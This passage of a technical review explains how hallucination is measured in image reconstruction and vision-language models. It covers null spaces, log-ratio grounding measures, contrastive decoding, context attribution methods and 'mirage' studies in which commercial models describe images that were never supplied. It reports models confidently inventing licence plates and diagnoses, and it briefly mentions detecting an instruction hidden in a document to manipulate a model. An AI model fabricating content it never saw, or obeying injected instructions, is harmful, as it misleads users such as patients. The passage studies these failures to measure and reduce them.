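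In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether a reconstruction could miss or invent a particular detail. They took a cyst from one brain scan, removed the part of it that an eightfold-accelerated MRI scan would register, and pasted the rest into another scan. The cyst still looked realistic but barely changed the measurements, and a U-Net's reconstruction didn't show it. If the patient had had this cyst, the network would have missed it. When they treated a mass the same way, its appearance changed considerably, because the scanner would have registered part of it. A reconstruction that fits the data therefore could not have invented that mass in its original form. The test doesn't need the true image, but somebody has to judge whether the pasted detail looks realistic.

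### Evidence from diffusion models and clinical scans

Many recent reconstruction programs use diffusion models as priors. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates hallucinations that are often visible as faults from plausible details that disagree with the true image. Neither the fit to the measurements nor the usual image-quality scores directly test for the second kind. For example, if only the sum of two pixel values is measured, the reconstruction (4, 6) would fit the data even if the true values were (7, 3).

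*Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026) reports tests on CT scans of walnuts with 20 to 180 X-ray views. With 20 views, the images still looked good but contained significant hallucinations. Networks that clean up a conventional reconstruction performed about as well as the diffusion models and ran up to 18 times faster.

Studies in which radiologists judge the images are more encouraging, though not all of them test whether the structures are real. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026), two neuroradiologists compared standard scans with diffusion reconstructions of scans taken twice as fast, without knowing which was which. The first reader, who saw images from all 80 patients, gave the accelerated images an average of 4.9 for the delineation of grey matter, white matter and ventricles,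 against 4.8 for the standard ones. The second saw images from only 21 patients and gave the accelerated ones 4.1 for grey and white matter, against 4.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. These delineation scores don't show whether the structures were in the right place.

*Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) checked a diffusion model's reconstructions of newborns' scans for added and missing structure. The model rarely removed anything, but it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. The experimenters simulated fast scans by discarding data from full ones, and they did not test whether the additions would change a diagnosis.

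Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning program for MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, some artifacts could have been mistaken for lesions, but other images from the same examinations ruled lesions out. The 84.8% is not a hallucination rate, since artifacts can have causes other than the prior. Errors can also hide disease. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a knee reconstruction that erased signs of a torn meniscus, and a brain reconstruction with an extra groove in the brain's surface.

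Few studies look for such errors, so it is hard to tell how common they are. According to *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), only 21.7% of 263 studies had human readers assess the images. Of the 63 studies that reported their scan acceleration, 11 recorded hallucinations or similar instability. Fourteen of the 63 used at least eightfold acceleration, and nine of those 14 had no reader assessment. This gap is serious because reconstructions become more prone to hallucination as acceleration increases, as *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes. *HalluGen* (2025) partly addresses it with a dataset for testing detectors, made from 1,450 MRI slices with artificial hallucinations in known places.

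### Noise and unknown measurements

The two-pixel scanner has no null space in the strict sense once it takes a second reading, because two readings determine two pixels. But noise of 0.1 in that reading produces an error of 10 in the difference between the pixels, so most of that difference still has to come from the prior. Bhadra and colleagues allow for this by including any direction that a scanner measures too weakly in a *generalised* null space, so the result depends on where they set the threshold. Brinkmann and colleagues instead use a continuous scale of sensitivity, because a CT scan can observe some directions strongly, others weakly and others not at all.

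Iagaru and colleagues showed the effect of noise by training networks to enlarge small images of handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise reconstructed the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the omitted digits. The network trained with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. The 9 fitted the measurements to within the noise, so the data could not rule it out.

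The split also fails if A is wrong. *Towards reconstructing experimental sparse-view X-ray CT data with diffusion models* (2026) found that when the assumed scanner geometry or physics didn't match the real one, the program bent structures out of place to fit the measurements. Part of the measured component is then also false, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

A language model has no known equivalent of the measurement matrix A. Its prompt isn't a set of linear measurements of the correct answer, and no formula gives the parts of the answer that the prompt determines, so nobody could have split the Air Canada chatbot's reply into a measured component and a null-space component. To find out what such a reply depends on, researchers have to change the prompt and compare the answers.

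## Measuring how much an output depends on the input

An input can affect a language model without changing its answer. A photograph that raises the probability of "blue" from 0.01 to 0.30 has a large effect even if "yellow" is still more probable. Researchers use such changes in probability to measure how much an output depends on the input in networks that have no measurement matrix.

### The log-ratio for a single answer

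The simplest measure needs two runs with the same question q, one with the photograph or document v and one without it (∅). It compares the probability of the same answer a in both:

log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, ∅)

This difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, or a *log-ratio*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and an increase of one nat makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, call the log-ratio the evidence advantage of an image.

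Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 before it receives a photograph of a yellow banana and 0.98 afterwards. The log-ratio is log(0.98/0.90), or 0.09 nats. If the photograph shows a blue banana instead, and the probability of "blue" rises from 0.01 to 0.60, the log-ratio for "blue" is log 60, or 4.1 nats. "Yellow" might also fall from 0.90 to 0.35, a log-ratio of −0.94 nats.

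The 0.09 is weak evidence that the model barely used the photograph, because it could hardly have been higher. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-ratio of "yellow" can't exceed log(1/0.90), or 0.11 nats. A low value shows that the photograph added little to what the weights already supplied, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered if the banana had been blue.

For a longer answer, the program adds up the log-ratios of the tokens. Both runs use the same earlier tokens, so the sum leaves out any influence that passes through the model's own words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads about a man born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence clearly depends on the document. The second depends on it indirectly, but would get a low score because the year is already in the model's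 own text.

### Measures for a whole dataset

For a dataset, the usual starting point is the *conditional mutual information* between answers A and images V, given the questions Q:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the *entropy*, the average of −log p for the correct answer, and measures the remaining uncertainty. The whole expression equals the average log-ratio of the correct answers when the probabilities are the data's own, not a model's estimates.

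Suppose 90% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, 10% are blue, and every photograph shows the colour clearly. A photograph then gives log(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats of information about the colour of a yellow banana and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats for a blue one. The average is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats. With 99% yellow bananas, it drops to 0.06. This average is a property of the dataset, so it is the same for every model. When it is low, ignoring the photographs increases a model's loss only slightly, which is one reason training can produce models that ignore them.

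Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real dataset, but Ahmed and colleagues show how a model can supply a lower limit. The program takes a question with its correct answer a and correct image v₀, adds K − 1 other images that could go with the same question, and computes the probability of a with each. Then

log K + E[log( p(a | q, v₀) / Σₖ p(a | q, vₖ) )] ≤ I(A; V | Q)

where E is the average over the dataset. If the model ignores the images, the fraction is always 1/K and the left side is zero. Ahmed and colleagues also give a cruder check that uses only right and wrong answers. In their ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image, and the accuracy gained from adding the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. As they note, these counts don't estimate the mutual information itself.

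To describe a model, they define its grounding as the average difference between its answers to two images:

G = E[ Σₐ p(a | Q, V) log( p(a | Q, V) / p(a | Q, V′) ) ]

V′ is a second image, drawn at random from those that go with the same question. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. G is therefore zero only if swapping the image never changes the answer probabilities.

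Suppose a model considers only two colours. For a yellow banana, it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.98 and "blue" 0.02. For a blue banana, it gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The divergence is 0.81 nats when a blue banana replaces a yellow one and 1.68 nats the other way round. In the dataset with 90% yellow bananas, two randomly drawn photographs differ in colour only 18% of the time, so G is 0.18 times the average divergence of 1.25, or 0.22 nats. With equal numbers of yellow and blue bananas, G would be 0.62 nats. The model is the same in both cases, so values of G are comparable only between models tested on the same images.

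G also does not measure accuracy. A model that answered "blue" for yellow bananas and "yellow" for blue ones would have a high G and be wrong every time.

### Contrastive decoding

The log-ratio can also change what a model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used it to make language models follow documents that contradict their weights. Their method, *context-aware decoding*, replaces the usual probability of each next token y with

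p̃(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]^α

where c is the document, x is the question with the text written so far, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. The term in brackets is the log-ratio before taking the logarithm. With α = 0 the model works as usual, and a larger α favours tokens that the document made more probable.

A model might assign "yellow" a probability of 0.65 and "blue" 0.30 with the photograph of the blue banana, and 0.90 and 0.01 without it. Even with the photograph, it would ordinarily answer "yellow". With α = 1, "yellow" scores 0.65²/0.90 = 0.47 and "blue" scores 0.30²/0.01 = 9, so "blue" gets about 95% of the total for the two.

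In an example from Shi and colleagues, Meta's language model LLaMA answered that Argentina had won two World Cups, even though the document it was given listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. They tested context-aware decoding on questions whose documents had the real answer replaced with a random name. A model passed if it gave the substituted name. The 30-billion-weight LLaMA passed in 9.6% of cases with normal decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and on the unaltered documents it fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The passing answers on the altered documents were false because the documents were false. Context-aware decoding makes answers depend more on the context, but whether that makes them more accurate depends on the document.

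Given the drop on unaltered documents, it may be better to apply the correction only where it is needed. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a program that compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at every step. A small divergence means the document has little effect on the next token, and a large one indicates a conflict between the document and the weights.

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, applied the same formula to images. They covered the image with random noise instead of leaving it out. One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less probable and the usual "yellow" and "green" become more probable. The run on the noised image therefore estimates the prior, which the program then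 subtracts. Other methods differ mainly in the comparison run. For example, M3ID uses no image, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

The ratio of a token's probabilities in the two runs can be large even when both probabilities are very small. Leng and colleagues therefore discard every token whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the most probable token's (β = 0.1). They reported large gains on POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes".

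Later work found other explanations for these gains. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a model that sees a noised photograph mostly answers "no", so subtracting that run's scores pushes its answers towards "yes" whether or not the object is there. On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes" too rarely, to 39.2% of the questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" to 54.0% of the questions, the method raised the share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

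The cut-off β can improve results by itself. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture. Sampling at random from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. Setting β = 0.1 excludes answers with a probability below 9.12%, which removes "yes" and makes the output always right. Always choosing the most probable answer (*greedy decoding*) would give the same result without a second run.

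Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended this criticism to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. When they replaced the log-ratio correction with random numbers of similar size and kept the cut-off, the captions scored at least as well as before.

These findings don't carry over directly to context-aware decoding. In their tests with substituted names, Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for both versions, and the answers were names, not "yes" or "no". Neither explanation can account for the rise from 9.6% to 37.7%, so the log-ratio itself probably moved the answers towards the document.

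### Dividing the credit among parts of the input

So far we have treated the input as a single unit. But a document can have a hundred sentences, and someone checking the Air Canada chatbot's answer would want to know which sentences led to it.

Machine translation was an early setting for this question, because each word of a translation depends on both the source sentence and the words the model has already generated. In 2021, Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov measured the two contributions with a technique called layerwise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the predicted word and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the shares of the source and of the earlier words add up to one. Models trained on more data tended to rely more on the source.

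Most methods for chatbots instead remove parts of the context and rerun the model to find *contributive* sources, the ones that caused the model to write a statement. A *corroborative* source supports the statement but may not have influenced it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence contributed to the false statement even though nothing in the document corroborates it.

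A document with two passages, A and B, that both give the answer to a question shows how three of these methods work. Suppose the model gives the correct answer these probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| A only | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| B only | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.2 |

The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). Unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to add up.

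*Leave-one-out* removes one passage at a time from the full document and records how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. Here the probability stays at 0.90 when either A or B is removed, so both passages get a score of zero, even though removing both would lower it to 0.10. The method also needs a separate run for every passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents approximations that need less computation. One of them computes the scores with a smaller model, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

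ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many parts at once. The program splits the document into sentences and makes a number of random masks, each of which keeps any given sentence with probability ½. For every mask, it runs the model on the remaining sentences and records the log-odds gⱼ of the original answer. It then looks for a constant b and one weight wᵢ per sentence that predict these log-odds, by minimising

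Σⱼ (gⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if mask j keeps sentence i and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ are the scores. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which makes sense because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. It also means that few runs are needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a document with 98 sentences.

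If the program omits the penalty and tries all four combinations of A and B, it gives each passage a weight of 2.2. The fit is poor because a weighted sum can't represent the fact that the second copy adds nothing. The fit predicts log-odds of −1.1 with neither passage and 3.3 with both, but the actual values are −2.2 and 2.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when many sentences repeat the same information, and suggest checking the predictions on masks not used in the fit.

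The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one by one, in every possible order. The score of a passage is the average change in the log-odds at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

Here d is the number of passages, S ranges over every subset of the passages other than i, and g(S) is the log-odds with only S in the prompt. The factorial factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i. Adding A first raises the log-odds by 4.4, and adding it second leaves them unchanged, so its score is the average, 2.2. B's score is also 2.2. Shapley values always add up to the full effect of the document, which here is 4.4.

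With two passages, the regression and the Shapley value agree. With ten copies of the same fact, each copy would have a Shapley value of 0.44 but a regression weight of less than 0.01, because the random masks almost never remove all ten copies and so the answer hardly ever changes. Computing exact Shapley values for 20 sentences takes more than a million runs. A common approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses a regression like ContextCite's but gives the most weight to masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two, ContextCite's equal weighting found more influential sentences, especially with few masks.

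They also tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two language models. Removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing the sentences that were most similar to the answer or that received the most attention from the model. When they hid an instruction in a document to manipulate the model, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case, because the model would not have produced the same output from its weights alone.

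Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### When the weights hold the same fact

The main obstacle for all these methods is overdetermination. Suppose the model in the table above had learned the answer in training and gave it 0.90 even without any passage. All four rows would then be identical, and leave-one-out, ContextCite and the Shapley value would each give both passages a score of zero, the same score an irrelevant passage would get. The Shapley value can divide credit between two passages because the program can remove both, but the model can't run without its weights, so the method can't divide credit between a passage and the weights.

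Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, took the opposite approach and added knowledge to the weights. They trained three language models further on one collection of documents and kept a second collection out of this training. For each multiple-choice question on cybersecurity, they picked three relevant passages from either collection, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o join them into one text while keeping track of where each came from. This gave 1,987 questions. The extra training raised one model's accuracy when answering without any documents from 42.2% to 76.6%, and another's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

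They then ran the attribution methods ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. TokenShapley computes a kind of Shapley value from the similarity between the activations for the answer and those for the context. TracLLM combines leave-one-out with runs that include only one passage. None of these methods labels passages by source, so Trinh and colleagues converted the scores into labels. For AttriBoT, for instance, they labeled a passage "context" if it had at least an average share of the positive scores and "weights" otherwise. They evaluated the labels only on questions that a model could answer without documents after the extra training but not before.

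The best accuracy was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversion rule wasn't the only problem, because on the two smaller models no other threshold on the scores separated the two kinds of passage much better than chance. The three methods that rely on the answer's probability also gave lower scores after the extra training, as expected from overdetermination.

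However, the labels record only whether a passage was in the extra training data, not whether the model used it. A model may well take its answer from a familiar passage. It also may not have needed the unfamiliar passages, since the selected questions were ones it could answer without documents. So the experiment shows that attribution scores don't reveal which passages a model has already learned, but it is weaker evidence about whether the scores reveal which source the model used for a particular answer.

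Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly in systems that search for passages and add them to the prompt. When a value such as a year appeared in both the passages and the answer, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model then gave the false value, its answer came from the context. If it kept the original value, its answer came from the weights. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the answers came from the weights in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result, depending on the model.

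They could then check how well different measures predicted the source. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen answer from the weights above a randomly chosen one from the context, so 0.5 is chance. They averaged the values over the six models, except for ContextCite, which they ran on only one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| With and without context, at the disputed value | 0.79 |
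| With and without context, over the whole sentence | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| ContextCite | 0.51 |
| Whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 |

The comparison with and without context did best when it looked only at the disputed value, because most other words in a sentence are predictable either way. But even this result overstates how well the comparison identifies the source of an answer. For one model, Abbas and colleagues separated the cases where it could give the original value without any passages from those where it couldn't. In the 220 cases where it could, only 29 answers came from the weights, and the other 191 followed the edited passage. Within this group, the result fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the comparison mostly measures whether the model could produce the original value unaided, rather than which source it used.

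The log-ratio in the yellow banana example has the same limitation. Whenever Abbas and colleagues used the best measure to flag answers as coming from the weights, more than half of the flags were wrong.

Their labels also partly reflect the model's judgement, because a model may read a passage and reject a value that looks implausible. One model kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the year was moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200.

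Brink and colleagues instead avoid overdetermination by first testing what a model knows and then building examples in which only the context or only the weights can supply the answer. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out cases in which the model could have used either source.

### Dependence on the wrong part of the input

A large effect of the input isn't always evidence of grounding. Suppose a model answers "green" to any banana photographed in a supermarket and "yellow" to any banana in a kitchen. The log-ratio of "green" could be several nats, and G would be well above zero, but the fruit's colour would have no effect on the answer. The bird classifier that relied on the water in the background had the same fault.

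Bendre and colleagues found something similar when they analyzed contrastive decoding. They looked at cases where a model answered "yes" when asked whether an object was in a photograph, and measured how much the log-odds of "yes" differed between the clear and the noised photograph. If the effect came from seeing the object, it should have been larger when the object was there. But a randomly chosen correct "yes" showed a larger effect than a randomly chosen false one only 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A second method, which compares the full image with only its least informative parts, raised this to 69%. Compared with those parts alone, the full image increased the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.1 when the object was present and 1.6 when it was absent.

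A simple classifier could detect from the network's activations whether the object was there, so the information was available inside the network. Other contents of the photograph may explain part of the effect. For example, a dining table could make the model more likely to report a chair. Measuring grounding in the colour of a banana would require two photographs that differ only in that colour, whereas a random swap changes the whole scene.

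## Removing or replacing the input

Removing the whole photograph and asking the question anyway is a cruder experiment than changing the colour of a banana. Any visual detail in the answer must then come from the question or the weights. The experiment works even on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, but it doesn't show how the same model behaves when the photograph is there.

### Questions about images nobody supplied

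In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, and sent the questions to commercial models with no image attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. The *mirage rate* is the percentage of answers that, as judged by GPT-5, neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty.

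The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they gave confident answers more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked about the same nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with convincing anatomical detail.

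The rate depends heavily on the prompt. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through APIs, but this difference largely disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. The judge looked only for hedging or a mention of the missing image, so a confident answer from general knowledge would count as a mirage even if it described no picture.

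To see what medical mirages contain, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from a skin mole photograph, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, without supplying any of them. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

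The prompt may have contributed to this skew. It falsely stated that an image was attached, called it "my" scan and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests there is something to diagnose. When GPT-5 was simply asked to interpret a nonexistent chest X-ray, it reported normal findings.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then gave four of the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) six standard tests, or *benchmarks*, with and without the images. They define the *mirage-score* as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Each model's average mirage-score was between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

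These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model got 70% right with the images and 50% right by guessing at random without them, its mirage-score would be 50/70, or 71%.

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate both accuracies for three models and three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). All values in the table are percentages, and the last column refers to a reduced version of each benchmark, explained below.

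| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
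| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than it scored without them. The counts may come from a different run, but the claim is still less general than it sounds.

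Their most extreme result comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights that can't process images. They trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every commercial image model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

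This result implies that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and answer options contains patterns that predict the right answer, which a model can learn from 100,000 practice questions. It doesn't show whether vision-language models ignore X-rays. Phantom-0 does test the models' behavior, since a dependable model would report that the image is missing however easy the question is to guess. Accuracy without images depends on whether the model answers anyway and on how easy the benchmark's questions are to guess.

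Some of that accuracy may also come from memory. Gemini-3-Pro's score without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, on both benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried this. The questions are public, so the model may have learned some of them, or their typical patterns, in training.

### Guessing and B-Clean

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the table than when they asked the questions as if the image were there. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

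They suggest that the model works in two modes, and that only the mirage mode uses hidden patterns in the questions. This is possible, but they tested only one model, and the added sentence also asked for reasons and came after an instruction to answer from the image. Either could have affected the model's accuracy. Whatever the explanation, a designer who relies on explicit guessing will probably miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

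Their alternative, *B-Clean*, has three main steps:

1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without images, and without mentioning that the images are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

This removed between 74% and 77% of each benchmark. But a lucky guess can also cause a question to be removed. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

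Ahmed and colleagues checked the same rule with five models, including the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rule would have removed 61% of their multiple-choice questions, but random guessing would have removed 70%. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The rule would have removed 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, which is the only result clearly above what chance could produce.

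B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly or not at all without the image, so some of the fall in accuracy in the last column of the table comes from the selection itself. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. B-Clean changed the order of the models on two benchmarks, but the swaps amount to about ten questions out of 514 and five out of 428, too few to be reliable.

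In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the newer models often noticed that an image was missing when the answer obviously depended on it. For questions about text in photographs, the five models explicitly declined 49% of the time on average and answered 33% of the time. They answered 86% of the microscopy questions and almost never declined. The remaining responses were empty, mostly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing 79% of the time, so it is hard to say how that model behaves.

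### Why training permits mirages

Training a vision-language model means lowering its loss, the average of −log p for the correct answer. The lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V) for a model that uses the images and H(A | Q) for one that ignores them. Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition is that ignoring the images therefore raises the lowest possible loss by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the images add about the answers.

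The extra loss from ignoring the image can be small. If 90% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", and the image always determines the answer, the extra loss is 0.47 bits per question. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so this equals the 0.33 nats calculated for the banana colours. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has this extra loss and still gets 90% of the questions right.

Even so, 0.47 bits is an incentive to use the images, and the best model is still one that uses them. The proposition doesn't show that training will stop before reaching that model. Ahmed and colleagues argue that it may, because the language part of the model has usually been trained extensively on text before it receives any images. The language part can quickly learn to predict most of the answers, which leaves little error for the image-processing part to learn from. Li and colleagues explained shortcuts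 in classifiers in much the same way.

The five-model test offers only limited support. Across the 50 combinations of model and subject area, models answered more often without the image in those where the image improved accuracy less (correlation −0.41). But the correlation nearly disappeared within each question format (−0.07 for multiple-choice questions and −0.05 for open-ended ones), so it mostly reflects a difference between the formats.

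The second proposition concerns what a model does when there is no image. Ordinary training never includes this case, so the loss doesn't depend on the model's answer to it. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, ∅) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given the question q. The banana model from the previous section gave "yellow" a probability of 0.98 for a yellow banana and 0.40 for a blue one. If 90% of the bananas in its training data were yellow and the rest were blue, then without a photograph it would give "yellow" a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.92. If one image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers almost as if it had received that image.

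This would explain the skew towards disease. Medical images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a question about a scan shows disease. But the averaging is an assumption, and the model could also go from the wording to a typical answer without representing any image internally. Both processes would often give the same output, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell them apart, as Ben-Levi and colleagues do in *Mirage Probes*.

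### Blank, noisy and wrong images

Researchers can also replace the image instead of leaving it out. For their main experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked each of 1,000 questions four times: with the right image, an all-black one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. They then trained models to decline to answer when the image was black or wrong.

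Another model judged the answers using a caption of the supplied image. It counted an answer as a mirage if the answer treated that image as the one the question was about. Answers that pointed out the problem, or described what a wrong image really showed, did not count. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion weights. The last column is an average over four training runs.

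| Input | What was counted | Original model | After training to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirages | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Right image | False refusals | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Each change to the input tests something different. Leaving out the image changes the input's format as well as its content, so it mainly shows what happens when an attachment is missing. A black image keeps the format and is easy to recognise, yet the original model usually answered as if the image showed the subject of the question. A model can reject an image of a different kind from the mismatch alone, for example when a question about a colonoscopy comes with an architectural photograph.

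Random noise also keeps the input's format, but it isn't a neutral replacement. Yin and colleagues found that a model given a noised photograph mostly answers "no" when asked whether an object is present, so its answers reflect its response to noise as well as its expectations about the object. Blurring can remove information gradually. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right image, refusals in one of their trained models rose from 22% to 75%.

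Replacing the image with a wrong one of the same kind is the hardest test, because the model has to compare the details of the image with the question. The answers are also the hardest to label. Two people labelling a sample disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with such images, but on only 13 of 140 with black ones. The wrong image may also happen to support the same answer as the original, though a check of 3,000 training pairs found only two plausible cases.

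Even with such images, a mirage rate measures only whether the model reports a mismatch. To find out where an answer came from, researchers still need a replacement image whose correct answer is known to differ from the original's.

### Training models to decline

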